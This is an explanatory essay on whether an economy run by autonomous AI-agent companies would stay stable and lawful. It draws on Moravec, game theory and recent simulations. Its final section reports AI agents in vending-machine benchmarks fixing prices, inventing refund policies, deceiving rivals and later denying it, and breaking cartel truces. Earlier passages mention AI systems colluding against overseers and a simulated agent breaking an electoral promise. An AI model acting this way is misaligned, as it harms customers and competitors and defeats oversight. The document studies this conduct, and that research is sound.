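# Stability and lawfulness of an economy run by autonomous corporate AI agents

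## What would an economy run by autonomous companies look like?

An autonomous company is a legal entity that owns property and makes contracts, and in which AI agents make every decision. An AI agent here means a program that takes a general instruction, works out a plan and carries it out with little supervision. In an economy of autonomous companies, these companies would produce nearly everything, compete for profit and be subject to the law, while people would live as customers, voters and pensioners. Nobody has built such an economy, but *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, describes one in unusual detail, including where the companies' money would come from, who would make their laws and what would happen to a company that broke them. In 1995, Moravec agreed with an interviewer that the arrangement was unstable.

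Whether he was right to agree depends on how profit-seeking agents would treat one another, whether competition and punishment would remove the lawbreakers among them, and whether the resulting order would still protect people once they no longer ran anything.

### What a company is in law

The law treats a corporation as a person separate from the people who own it or work for it. It can own property, sign contracts, owe debts, sue and be sued in its own name. It keeps its property and contracts even after every shareholder and manager has changed, so one can imagine it continuing with no human managers at all.

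Most corporations also have limited liability, so shareholders can lose at most what they paid for their shares. If a company with assets of $1 million does $5 million of damage, the victims can collect at most $1 million and must bear the other $4 million themselves. Dissolution ends a company's legal existence. A liquidator sells its assets and pays its creditors as far as the money goes, and the registrar then removes the company from the register.

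Moravec noted that existing law lets corporations own property and make contracts but grants them no right to life, so competitors, creditors and courts may all kill one. He thought that fines, operating restrictions and dissolution would work even on a corporation with no humans to fine or imprison. An article in Fortune (2015) gives the reasoning behind that view. Punishment works by frustrating the offender's goals, and a corporation's main goal is money, so a fine deters it. The authorities can also void its contracts, bar it from markets or put its conduct under outside oversight.

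### Moravec's scheme

In this scheme, autonomous companies begin as ordinary firms. Moravec expected four generations of general-purpose robots, with onboard computers improving from a billion instructions per second in the first (2000 to 2010) to three trillion in the fourth (2030 to 2040). A fourth-generation robot would turn a goal as loose as "earn a living" into a detailed program. *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995), a *Wired* profile of Moravec, described machines replacing a corporation's people first on the assembly lines, then in bookkeeping, product design and planning, and finally in management, once computers could learn from past performance. Moravec forecast that by about 2040 people would do no job better than robots.

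Full automation leaves nobody with wages to spend. Money would accumulate in the robot-run industries and prices would fall. In what Moravec called the ridiculous extreme, the robots would fill warehouses with goods that no one could buy. Shareholders would still receive dividends, but he doubted that a voting majority would long tolerate a small class of hereditary owners. James Albus, head of automation at the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested in the early 1980s that every citizen should receive stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Moravec himself proposed extending Social Security, the American state pension. The government would tax the robot companies, pay out the proceeds as pensions, and gradually lower the retirement age towards birth.

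Companies' taxes would fund people's pensions, which people would then spend on the companies' products. Moravec expected tax to be a company's biggest expense and "choosy human customers" its main source of income, which means that the companies as a group would be competing for money they had recently paid in tax. Ordinary manufactured goods would be too cheap to earn much, so a company would have to keep inventing things people wanted just to cover its tax bill, and it would fail if nobody bought from it. A community that taxed too heavily would lose revenue, because companies could move away.

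It is less clear who would receive the profit. Reviewers found a harsher view of ownership in Moravec's later book *Robot*. According to The Globe and Mail, he argued that companies that squandered resources on paying their owners would become uncompetitive. The Futurist (1999) described robot corporations that people would own only nominally. On that view, a company needs profit to pay its taxes, survive and grow, and little is left for shareholders.

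In Moravec's scenario, people would keep control by voting. He saw neither precedent nor motive for giving robots the vote, and he thought the main job of voters in the twenty-first century would be to protect their retirement benefits. He had few qualms about keeping superior machines in what he called bondage. He argued that enslaving a human takes force and constant vigilance, but a builder can make a robot that enjoys its role.

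The laws that voters made would then be built into the companies themselves. In this design, a corporate mind has two layers. Powerful reasoning and simulation modules make plans and predict their results, while much simpler conditioning modules score those results as good or bad, which determines what the company wants. Humans would dictate the scoring layer. Moravec proposed an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, perhaps the entire body of corporate law, including its human-rights and competition provisions, with weights to settle conflicts between them. Such a company would have no desire to cheat. It might still find creative readings of a statute, so he allowed for a period of tuning to bring the rules back to their intended spirit. The scheme depends mostly on this internalised law, which works through the company's desires rather than fear of a penalty,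 and how to build it is a separate problem.

Moravec added two backup rules. A police clause would require law-abiding companies to act together against a "rogue" company, meaning one that broke the law by design, accident or malice. They would withhold their services from it or, if necessary, use force. A breakup clause would require a company that grew too large to split into competing companies. Moravec also wanted to limit the powers that companies could sell to people, so that no customer could buy the means to cause mayhem.

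The police clause depends on the breakup clause because a company larger than all the others combined could withstand a boycott. The breakup clause also depends on the police clause, since nothing else can deal with a company that becomes an outlaw by refusing to divide. Moravec did not say how large a company could grow before it had to divide, or how the others would agree that one of them had become an outlaw. He also did not present the arrangement as permanent. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, he wrote of "tame" superintelligences that would support people "for a while", given advance planning and diligent maintenance.

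### "It is unstable"

Platt asked whether companies programmed to obey the law and pay their taxes, but also to compete, would look for loopholes, as businesses already do, and steal from each other and cheat the tax office. Moravec granted that a malfunction could always produce a rogue corporation, and he answered with the police clause and the breakup clause. Platt replied that this was a second set of rules to deal with robots that broke the first set, and that the system still seemed fundamentally unstable.

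"It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people created it, and that crafting the machines and the corporate laws that control them would be "the most important thing humanity ever does".

This concession does not imply that the companies' rules are about to fail, just as having police and courts does not imply that a country's law against theft is about to collapse. Platt's objection applies when one fault disables both sets of rules at once. Suppose there are 100 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of turning outlaw. If they fail independently, the expected number of outlaws is one, and the chance of ten or more is below one in ten million. The remaining law-abiding companies can probably deal with a handful of outlaws. If all 100 instead run copies of the same agent, with the same hidden flaw and a 1 per cent chance that it shows itself, the expected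 number of outlaws is still one. But in that 1 per cent of cases all 100 companies turn outlaw together, leaving none to apply the police clause.

The breakup clause would certainly increase the number of companies, but it would not add diversity if a company split into two copies of the same mind. Moravec hoped the clause would ensure "diversity and multiplicity", and the police clause depends on diversity.

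### Equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

"Unstable" has a more exact meaning in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An arrangement is unstable if it is not an equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each party, such that no party could do better by changing only its own choice. Driving on the right is an equilibrium in France because a driver who alone switched to the left would risk a crash. Parties mostly keep to an equilibrium without outside enforcement. They tend to abandon an unstable arrangement unless something else, such as a fine or the loss of future business, changes what they stand to gain.

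The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known case of a good arrangement that is not an equilibrium. In a commercial version, companies A and B agree to exchange goods of a certain quality, and each must ship before it can inspect what the other has sent. Each can keep the agreement or break it by shipping junk. The numbers are profits, in any unit.

| | B keeps the arrangement | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
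| **A keeps the arrangement** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 0, B earns 5 |
| **A breaks it** | A earns 5, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

If B ships sound goods, A earns 3 by doing the same and 5 by shipping junk. If B ships junk, A earns 0 by shipping sound goods and 1 by shipping junk. A therefore earns more by shipping junk whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. If the companies meet only once, the only stable outcome, or equilibrium, is that both ship junk and earn 1 each, although each would earn 3 if both shipped sound goods.

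The order of the four payoffs (5 > 3 > 1 > 0) makes this a prisoner's dilemma. For companies that meet repeatedly, theorists usually add the condition that two honest partners must earn more in total (6) than a cheat and its victim (5), so that taking turns cheating is no better than honest trade.

Law can change the game by changing the payoffs. Suppose a court always takes a fine F from any company that ships junk. Cheating an honest partner then earns 5 − F, which is less than the 3 from honest trade whenever F is above 2. Cheating another cheat earns 1 − F, which is less than the 0 from dealing honestly with a cheat whenever F is above 1. Any certain fine above 2 therefore makes honest trade the equilibrium. Internalised law would have the same effect, even without a court. If the agent's scoring layer subtracts more than 2 for a breach of contract, the company has no reason to commit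 one.

### Cooperation with whom, and stability of what

Cooperation means keeping to an arrangement that leaves its parties better off than if they all broke it. Defection means breaking it for one's own gain. Neither word implies approval, because the same table describes a cartel. Suppose A and B are the only two sellers of a machine part and secretly agree to keep its price high. If both keep to the agreement, they earn 3 each. If only A undercuts, it takes B's customers and earns 5. If both undercut, the price drops to the competitive level and they earn 1 each.

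The company that defects from the cartel by undercutting its partner is obeying competition law, while the partner that cooperates with the cartel is breaking it. Customers, who are not included in the table, benefit from the defection. Economists call it collusion when companies hold prices above the competitive level, and they often use the word even when the companies never made an agreement and only learned not to undercut one another.

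Moravec's police clause requires many rival companies to act together against an outlaw, at some loss to each, while his antitrust provisions forbid the same companies to coordinate on price. His scheme therefore needs companies that are good at the first kind of cooperation and bad at the second, but the ability to detect and punish companies that break ranks would help equally with both.

Stability could mean at least three separate things here: that the companies keep trading peacefully with one another, that they keep obeying the law, and that the law keeps protecting people. Platt and Moravec spoke of the whole system as unstable, but one kind of stability can last without the others. A cartel that covered every industry would be peaceful but unlawful. If the pension laws fell out of date, the companies could obey them fully while pensioners went short. Moravec's forecast for companies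 left unsupervised in space has lasting peace among the machines but no protection for people. He expected little warfare, because fighting wastes energy and "a third entity can eat the pieces", and he did not think humanity would last long beside them.

### How economists now frame the question

Economists have since taken up the subject, so far mostly as a list of open problems. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for a handbook of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, starts from what AI companies say they are trying to build. One yardstick it mentions is an agent that can follow an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The last of OpenAI's five stages of AI development consists of systems that can "function as entire entities", doing the work of an organisation.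 None of this requires a robot body, so offices may lose their human workers before factories do, the reverse of Moravec's order.

Hadfield and Koh are not convinced that models of human behaviour predict what such agents will do. The models might apply because developers build AI systems by optimisation and economists model people as optimisers. Some experiments also find that large language models choose much as the agents in economics textbooks would. But Hadfield and Koh think the evidence is thin, other researchers dispute whether language models have stable preferences, and findings about one generation of language models may not hold for the next. Small departures from human behaviour can also grow large when many agents respond to each other.

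Hadfield and Koh worry most that an agent may optimise very well while its makers remain unsure what it is optimising. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and the model then also advised a user with marital troubles to try hiring an assassin. The payoff table above rests on the assumption that each company wants the profit in its cell, so nobody can fill in the numbers without knowing what the agent wants.

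AI agents may also have options that people lack. They might read each other's source code before choosing, and Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium even when the prisoner's dilemma is played only once. Hadfield and Koh add that an agent might choose what to remember, or change its preferences partway through a game because acting on the new preferences would better satisfy the old ones.

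The law for such an economy is also incomplete. A firm must register before it can sue or be sued, and no such register exists for AI agents. One option is to hold a known person or firm liable for everything an agent does, but few legal systems hold anyone liable for what they could neither foresee nor control. The alternative in Hadfield and Koh is to make the agent a legal person, like a corporation, with assets that a court can seize. Moravec's companies would be legal persons of this sort from the start.

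According to Hadfield and Koh's survey, human firms stop growing partly because people can pass on only so much of what they know, and because most people dislike work and need supervision. AI agents can share information almost instantly, and their designers can try to leave out the dislike of work. The survey cites a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which falling costs of organisation shift an economy quite suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. If that model is any guide, the breakup clause, which Moravec added as an extra safeguard, would be in constant use.

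In an earlier version of their survey, from September 2025, Hadfield and Koh summarise a result by Ely and Szentes that threatens the flow of money between companies and pensioners. In Ely and Szentes's model, machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some machines are mutants that tend to proliferate faster than the rest, and the market cannot perfectly tell them from sound ones. The mutants spread in every stable equilibrium, until AI producing AI makes up all economic activity and human consumption has fallen to zero. The result depends on the market's failure to tell the two apart, which good inspection might correct. Otherwise, the companies would not need the human customers on whom Moravec's scheme relies.

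## Would profit-seeking agents cooperate if nobody enforced it?

In the prisoner's dilemma above, two companies that deal only once should both ship junk unless a fine deters them. But most companies expect to deal again, and a supplier that hopes for another order next week could lose it by cheating today. Some writers on AI have argued that this kind of self-interest would lead intelligent machines to cooperate.

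### The case for convergence

The argument owes most to the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Around 1980 he invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. In each round, two cooperators earned 3 points each and two cheats earned 1 each, while a cheat facing a cooperator earned 5 and left the cooperator with 0. Axelrod recounts on his *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site* that the simplest program, tit for tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Tit for tat won again in a larger tournament with 62 entries, even though entrants knew the results of the first. It can never outscore its opponent in a match, but it settles into long runs of cooperation with any program that will reciprocate, while cheats mostly earn 1 point a round from each other. In *The Evolution of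 Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod concluded that successful programs do not cheat first, retaliate when cheated, forgive afterwards and are easy for others to understand.

He also worked out how tit-for-tat could spread among cheats. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. Earning 1 in every round forever is then worth 1/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, two companies that always cheat each other earn 10 each, while two tit-for-tat companies earn 3 a round, or 30 each. A tit-for-tat company that meets a cheat earns 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which is worth 9, so a lone tit-for-tat company does slightly worse than the cheats around it. But if a fraction p of its dealings are with other tit-for-tat companies, it earns an average of 30p + 9(1 − p), which is more than 10 when p exceeds 1/21, or just under 5 per cent.

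The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall applied this reasoning to AI in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*. In a talk on the same theme, he described a "moral ladder". In many populations, he said, the strategy that does best is slightly nicer than the average, because its followers find one another and cooperate while everyone else keeps cheating. The average then rises, and a slightly nicer strategy can spread. Much nicer strategies get "eaten alive" if they arrive too early. In the example above, a company that cooperated unconditionally would earn nothing from cheats, so it would need a third of its dealings to be with other unconditional cooperators, and any cheat that found it could take 5 a round indefinitely.

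Hall thought an AI could learn all this by reading, without having to cheat and suffer the results. He also thought it would have more reason than a person to act on what it learned. An AI has no fixed lifespan, so it has more future business to lose and more time in which somebody may find out what it did.

In his slides on cooperation among intelligent systems, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that conflict harms both sides and so gives them a motive to create a "Rational Peace". Suppose two equally strong companies want a mine worth 100, and a fight would cost each of them 20. Each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each on average. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than 30. But Omohundro thought the peace would need to be maintained, so he called for a social contract that the participants enforce, with a limit on how powerful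 any one of them can become.

The tournaments are weaker evidence than they look, because a program's score depends on which other programs enter. *AI Mediators* (2025), a position paper on the design of AI agents, notes that an agent does well in such contests only if nobody has designed its opponent to exploit its cooperation. Profit-seeking companies would have a strong incentive to design such opponents.

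### How patient must a company be?

The payoff table shows how much the future has to matter. Suppose companies A and B both follow a strict rule: ship sound goods until the other company cheats, then ship junk for ever. A company that keeps to the arrangement earns 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ). A company that cheats earns 5 now and 1 in every later round. Honesty pays if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

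Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5, meaning each company must value the next round at least half as much as the present one. Tit for tat punishes less severely and needs a δ of at least 2/3, since a company could otherwise profit by cheating in one round and cooperating again in the next.

This assumes that the victim always notices cheating. In practice, the victim may mistake bad goods for bad luck, so suppose it detects each act of cheating with probability q. A company that cheats once gains 2 today. With probability q, it then earns 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Honesty is at least as profitable as cheating if q × 2δ/(1 − δ) is at least 2, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). If detection is certain, the minimum δ is 0.5, as before. If the victim detects one act of cheating in ten, the minimum rises to 1/1.1,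 or about 0.91.

If a company discounts the future only because of interest, at a rate of r per round, then δ is 1/(1 + r) and the condition simplifies to q ≥ r. So with these payoffs, the chance of detection per round must be at least the interest rate per round.

Faster trading helps sustain cooperation only if faults are also detected faster. Machines that trade every second lose almost no interest between one trade and the next, which seems to make them patient enough to cooperate. But if only an annual audit can reveal a fault, dividing the year into millions of rounds reduces the chance of detection per round about as much as it reduces the interest.

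Hall's point about long lives also fits badly with Moravec's scheme, in which companies have no right to life and compete hard to survive. A company that faces 10 per cent interest and a 20 per cent chance of failing each year has a yearly δ of 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73. If it deals with its partner once a year, the partner must detect at least 37.5 per cent of cheating to keep the company honest.

### The folk theorem

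A high δ makes honest trade an equilibrium, along with many other arrangements. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem because it was widely known among them before anyone published it. When δ is close enough to 1, an equilibrium exists for any achievable set of average payoffs that gives each player more than it could secure against hostile partners. In the shipping example, a company can always secure 1 by shipping junk, so an equilibrium exists for any achievable payoffs that give each company more than 1.

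Some of these equilibria are unpleasant. Suppose both companies ship sound goods in odd rounds, but in even rounds B ships sound goods and A ships junk. A then averages 4 per round and B averages 1.5. If B ever departs from this pattern, both ship junk in every later round and B earns 1 in each. With δ at 0.85 or above, B does best to keep to the pattern. A cartel is another equilibrium, because sellers who value future profits enough won't undercut each other, just as patient suppliers won't cheat. Larger cartels need more patience. If every company expects all the others to cheat, each does best to cheat, however much it values the future.

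The theorem therefore shows that patient companies could sustain cooperation, but not that they would. Even where cooperative equilibria exist, one still has to explain how the players come to coordinate on them, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Where the companies start matters a good deal, because it is hard for one company to abandon a settled custom alone. Omohundro's example is Sweden, where all the traffic had to switch from the left side of the road to the right together, one morning in September 1967.

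*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six language models, released in 2024 and 2025, would cooperate when told to maximise their own points in four games of the prisoner's dilemma type. When the models played only once, nearly all of them defected throughout. The researchers then added arrangements that can all, in theory, support full cooperation. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 100 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 7 with no arrangement, 59 when they met the same partner repeatedly, 70 with a mediator that could act for them and 80 with binding contracts. When they changed partners every round and could look up each partner's record, they averaged 32, or 23 if they could also see the records of that partner's past partners.

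Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which higher-scoring models took a growing share. When models played the same partner repeatedly, the average score rose from 59 to 99. With no arrangement, it fell to 2 because the less selfish models disappeared from the population. These results support Hall's ladder, but only for companies with lasting relationships.

### Agents that can read each other

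Agents that can read each other's code may be able to cooperate even if they deal only once. In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each company submits a program that can read the other company's program before it acts. Suppose A submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If B submits the same program, both earn 3. If B submits anything else, A's program ships junk and B earns at most 1. The same holds for A, so neither company can gain by switching programs.

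An extra space in B's code would stop the two programs cooperating. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" for this reason and study programs that simulate their opponent to see what it does. Two such programs could simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, describes a program that avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability, and otherwise simulating its opponent and copying the result. If that probability is 1 per cent, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 steps on average, and both programs cooperate. Other programs cooperate only if they can prove that the opponent will. Oesterheld showed that the two types also cooperate with each other, so companies would not all have to use the same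 type.

Even when programs can read each other's code, many equilibria are possible. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for this setting, and two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. In simulations, Duclaux and colleagues found that programs cooperated more when they were more transparent to each other. They worry about this because the cooperating programs they have in mind are AI systems colluding against their overseers. Companies would likewise find it easier to run a cartel if they could read each other's pricing code.

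Hall proposed that an AI publish only the source code of its utility function, the part that determines its goals. Other companies could then see whether it valued keeping its contracts, without learning its trade secrets.

The obstacle to all these proposals is showing that the published code is the code that runs. Tennenholtz assumes a shared computer that receives and executes both programs, so neither agent can substitute a different one. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), which extends the idea to companies reading each other's bylaws, assumes that each institution can see the other's true operating procedures. A real company could publish an honest program and run a different one. Secure chips can certify which file they have loaded, but other companies would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the certificate would not show whether the company had a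 second agent doing business elsewhere. Nobody can reliably read a language model's goals from the billions of numbers that largely make it up. Omohundro wrote that a stable social contract would need technologies including provably limited hardware and source code and utility functions that agents can reveal. He added that people would need AIs to design these systems and would have to trust those AIs.

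If the companies hand their programs to a trusted shared computer, they have already accepted some outside enforcement. The computer does not have to punish anyone, but somebody must build it, run it and keep it trustworthy.

### What breaks cooperation

Suppose two tit-for-tat companies occasionally make mistakes, such as sending a bad batch by accident. When one does, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and the feud continues until another mistake happens to end it. Over a long period, even if mistakes are rare, the pair spend equal time in all four cells of the payoff table and average 2.25 instead of 3. The strict rule does worse, because if each company makes a mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, cooperation ends for good after about 50 rounds, which fast traders could reach in a minute. Forgiveness helps, but with these payoffs and δ near 1, a company that lets more than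 about a third of offences pass makes it profitable for its partner to cheat on purpose.

If two companies know they will deal exactly ten times, neither has anything to lose by cheating in the tenth round. Since both will cheat in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, they have nothing to lose by cheating in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Tewolde and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each repeated game an 80 per cent chance of continuing after every round, so no model knew which round was the last. A company heading for insolvency may know which round is its last. Omohundro cites a result by the game theorist Robert Aumann in which cooperation survives a known ending if the players' reasoning ability is limited. More capable agents might therefore cooperate less when they know which round is the last.

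A company that can dissolve itself and register again under a new name leaves its bad record behind. If it does so after every round, it earns 5 each time from partners who trust newcomers, less the cost of the new name. Honesty is more profitable only if that cost is above 2, the same threshold as for a court's fine. Otherwise, other companies must distrust every newcomer, which penalises honest ones. The models in *CoopEval* made the problem worse because they cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history.

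**Unequal power.** Hall himself warned that differences in ability among AIs could be much larger than among people and could cancel the pressure to return favours. The threat of losing a partner's business deters a company from cheating only if it needs that business. Suppose company A can cheat company B and then earn v per round from other customers, instead of 1. If cheating is always detected, the threshold for δ becomes 2/(5 − v), which is 0.8 when v is 2.5. When v is 3, A loses nothing if B leaves, so no δ below 1 is high enough.

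Force works in a similar way. In the earlier example, the mine is worth 100 and fighting costs each side 20. If A now has a 95 per cent chance of winning, a fight is worth 75 to A and −15 to B, so B would rather hand over the whole mine than fight. There is still peace, as Omohundro's argument predicts, but B gets nothing. His slides leave open whether two entities of different power can coexist at all.

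Hall's answer was comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In his example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys in an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make one of either. If you trade him 12 widgets for 8 doohickeys, you save half an hour and he saves four. This shows that you do better by trading with Joe than by leaving him alone. It does not show that you would rather trade with him than take his workshop, which matters most when one side is far stronger.

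### Two simulated societies

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tested cooperation in a marketplace of 18 agents, all running the language model DeepSeek-V3. In the prompt, they told each agent that it had no loyalty to others and that its only goal was to maximise its own utility. Each agent could make only one of three goods. Making a unit lowered its utility by 1, and consuming a unit of either of the other two goods raised it by 3. Agents bartered with seven to nine neighbours, and could accept an offer, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Stocks shrank by a fifth each round, so hoarding was not worthwhile.

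Each market ran for 200 rounds. Ng and Shen added programs that always cheated: 4 after round 50, another 4 after round 100 and 8 more after round 150, bringing cheats to 47 per cent of the market. In all eight versions the agents could talk freely and see each partner's past behaviour, and seven versions added a formal mechanism. The figures are the honest agents' average utility, added up over the rounds.

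| Added to free communication | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop and choose partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator with fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Nothing | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court that hears complaints | 206 | 189 | 852 |
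| Power to pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

In Ng and Shen's results, the market with no formal mechanism did not collapse, although they open by claiming that unconstrained self-interested agents drift into defection until trade collapses. Honest agents in that market lost only about a tenth of their utility even when nearly half the traders were cheats, and the market did better than four of the seven with mechanisms. Repeated-game theory predicts this, since the agents met the same neighbours repeatedly, remembered everything and could not change their names.

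When both sides delegated a trade to the mediator, the simulation exchanged the goods simultaneously, so neither could cheat. Agents used it for 57.8 per cent of trades, and nobody cheated in the rest. The mediator charged nothing and could not take a bribe, so it resembles Tennenholtz's shared computer more than any broker in business today. Contracts carried a penalty of 6 for breach, but agents still broke 21 per cent of those that fell due. With contracts, agents completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the market with no mechanism.

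Ng and Shen say that the power to punish failed because each agent left the burden of punishing to others. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a market where nobody used the power should have done about as well as the market without it. Instead, agents with the power earned far less, even in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived. Chance may account for part of the gap, since each version ran only once. In a later test, Ng and Shen added saboteurs driven by a language model to the mediated market. The most damaging set of instructions to the saboteurs cut honest agents' utility by 13.3 per cent, but the first and crudest set appeared to raise it by 14 per cent. The mediated market's 29 per cent lead over the market with no mechanism is more convincing than the order of the versions in the middle of the table.

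Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, ran 24 simulated worlds, each with six agents based on GPT or DeepSeek models, for up to 25 days. An agent began with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day plus a little for each call to its model, and dropped out at zero. Three computer-security puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, were the only source of new energy. The agents were given no market or economic strategy, but they could talk, vote, stand for office and give energy away. Most worlds included an instruction to survive, but removing it made little difference.

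Agents transferred energy in most of the worlds. In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, they made 86 transfers. Thirty-four went to agents that could not otherwise have met the next day's charge, and 30 of those recipients were still running after that charge. Across all 24 worlds, Zhang and Shang counted 20 loans that the borrower repaid within a day. In a separate world with no puzzles to solve, the agents exchanged 83 messages but transferred no energy.

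In half of the 12 worlds, the elected leader decided who got the puzzles. In the other half, the leader had no power and the system assigned them at random. Leaders with power gave themselves more of the work and made the agents' fortunes more unequal, but fewer working days were lost and the longest spells without work were shorter. Candidates also offered work in exchange for votes. One agent promised another a puzzle in return for its support, won the election and gave all three puzzles to others. It later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it." Zhang and Shang found only two clear breaches of this kind, but they counted a breach only when the candidate had won, controlled the work and had no unmet condition as an excuse. The agents fulfilled 15 of the 54 promises of work made across all the worlds.

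In four worlds, Zhang and Shang let agents keep running regardless of their energy balance. Compared with matched worlds where agents could run out of energy, transfers fell from 41 to 1, and rescues of agents about to drop out fell from 12 to none. The agents still competed for office and traded votes for work.

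## What do AI agents do today when told to run a business for profit?

The agents in those simulated societies bartered goods or competed for puzzles. Since 2025, other researchers have given language models something closer to a company, with money, suppliers, customers and an instruction to make a profit. Much of this work comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that usually tests a model by having it run a vending machine. The models come mainly from Anthropic (Claude, including versions called Sonnet, Opus and Fable), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Moonshot AI (Kimi).

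### The vending-machine test

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It searches the internet for suppliers, haggles with them by email, sets prices, restocks the machine and handles refund requests. Some suppliers overcharge, switch the goods or go out of business. The machine costs $2 a day, and a run ends early if the model fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. The prompt sets maximising profits and bank balance as the model's primary goal, and the year-end balance as the sole measure of its performance.

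In a 2026 study with Andon Labs, Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School examined how models behave in this business. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, they tested 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-5.1. Some agents ran alone, while others shared a market in groups of four and could email their rivals. Soltes and Jung told the agents to maximise profits, but neither encouraged nor forbade cutting legal or ethical corners.

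They found a "broad pattern" of misconduct. Agents denied refunds by calling defects normal product variation, invented company policies to avoid processing returns, and fixed prices with competitors. Soltes said the agents did all of this deliberately to maximise profit. He added that their reasoning logs can sometimes read like evidence of a "guilty mind", which criminal law uses to establish intent. Three agents formed a cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member found another undercutting the agreed prices and called this a "declaration of war".

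The agents also paid a fee for the text they generated, including their reasoning, which gave them a financial reason not to check whether they owed a customer a refund. In their logs, the agents went from weighing each refund request to dismissing most of them, often without review.

### Cartels in the Arena

Andon Labs' own posts give more detail on how often models collude and which ones do. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but Andon Labs scores each model on its own balance. In the July 2026 round, according to Inc. Russia, each model used a human name, which hid its identity from its rivals, but not the fact that it was an AI. Customers almost always bought the cheapest option.

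In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel with all three of its rivals, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. They agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to a summary by Claude World. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that while Opus 4.6 was fixing prices with its rivals, it also sent them to expensive suppliers, denied doing so months later, and sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a large markup.

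Its successors' behaviour varied. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier versions did, and that testers found no deception or attempts to gain power over rivals. But in one case it joined a cartel, raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent and noted a little later that the collusion had "held perfectly". It also warned competitors that it would start a price war if they broke the agreement.

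Andon Labs published *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) less than two weeks later. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 was the only model that proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to fix prices, while GPT-5.5 never accepted any. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This is at best weak evidence that Fable 5 is more collusive, since two equally collusive models would differ by at least this much about one time in ten.

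The July round set Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. According to Inc. Russia, the first cartel began when Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost them $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 cut its price to $2.14 too. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded that Opus 5 be fined or disqualified, although Sol had broken the agreement first. An agent can evidently also use a channel for reporting misconduct to attack a competitor.

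Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. It tried to divide the market by product, and it sold rivals discounted wholesale goods only if they charged the retail prices it wanted. It also agreed to minimum prices while planning to undercut them. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it broke 11 truces across the runs, compared with 2 for Sol and 1 for Kimi K3. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

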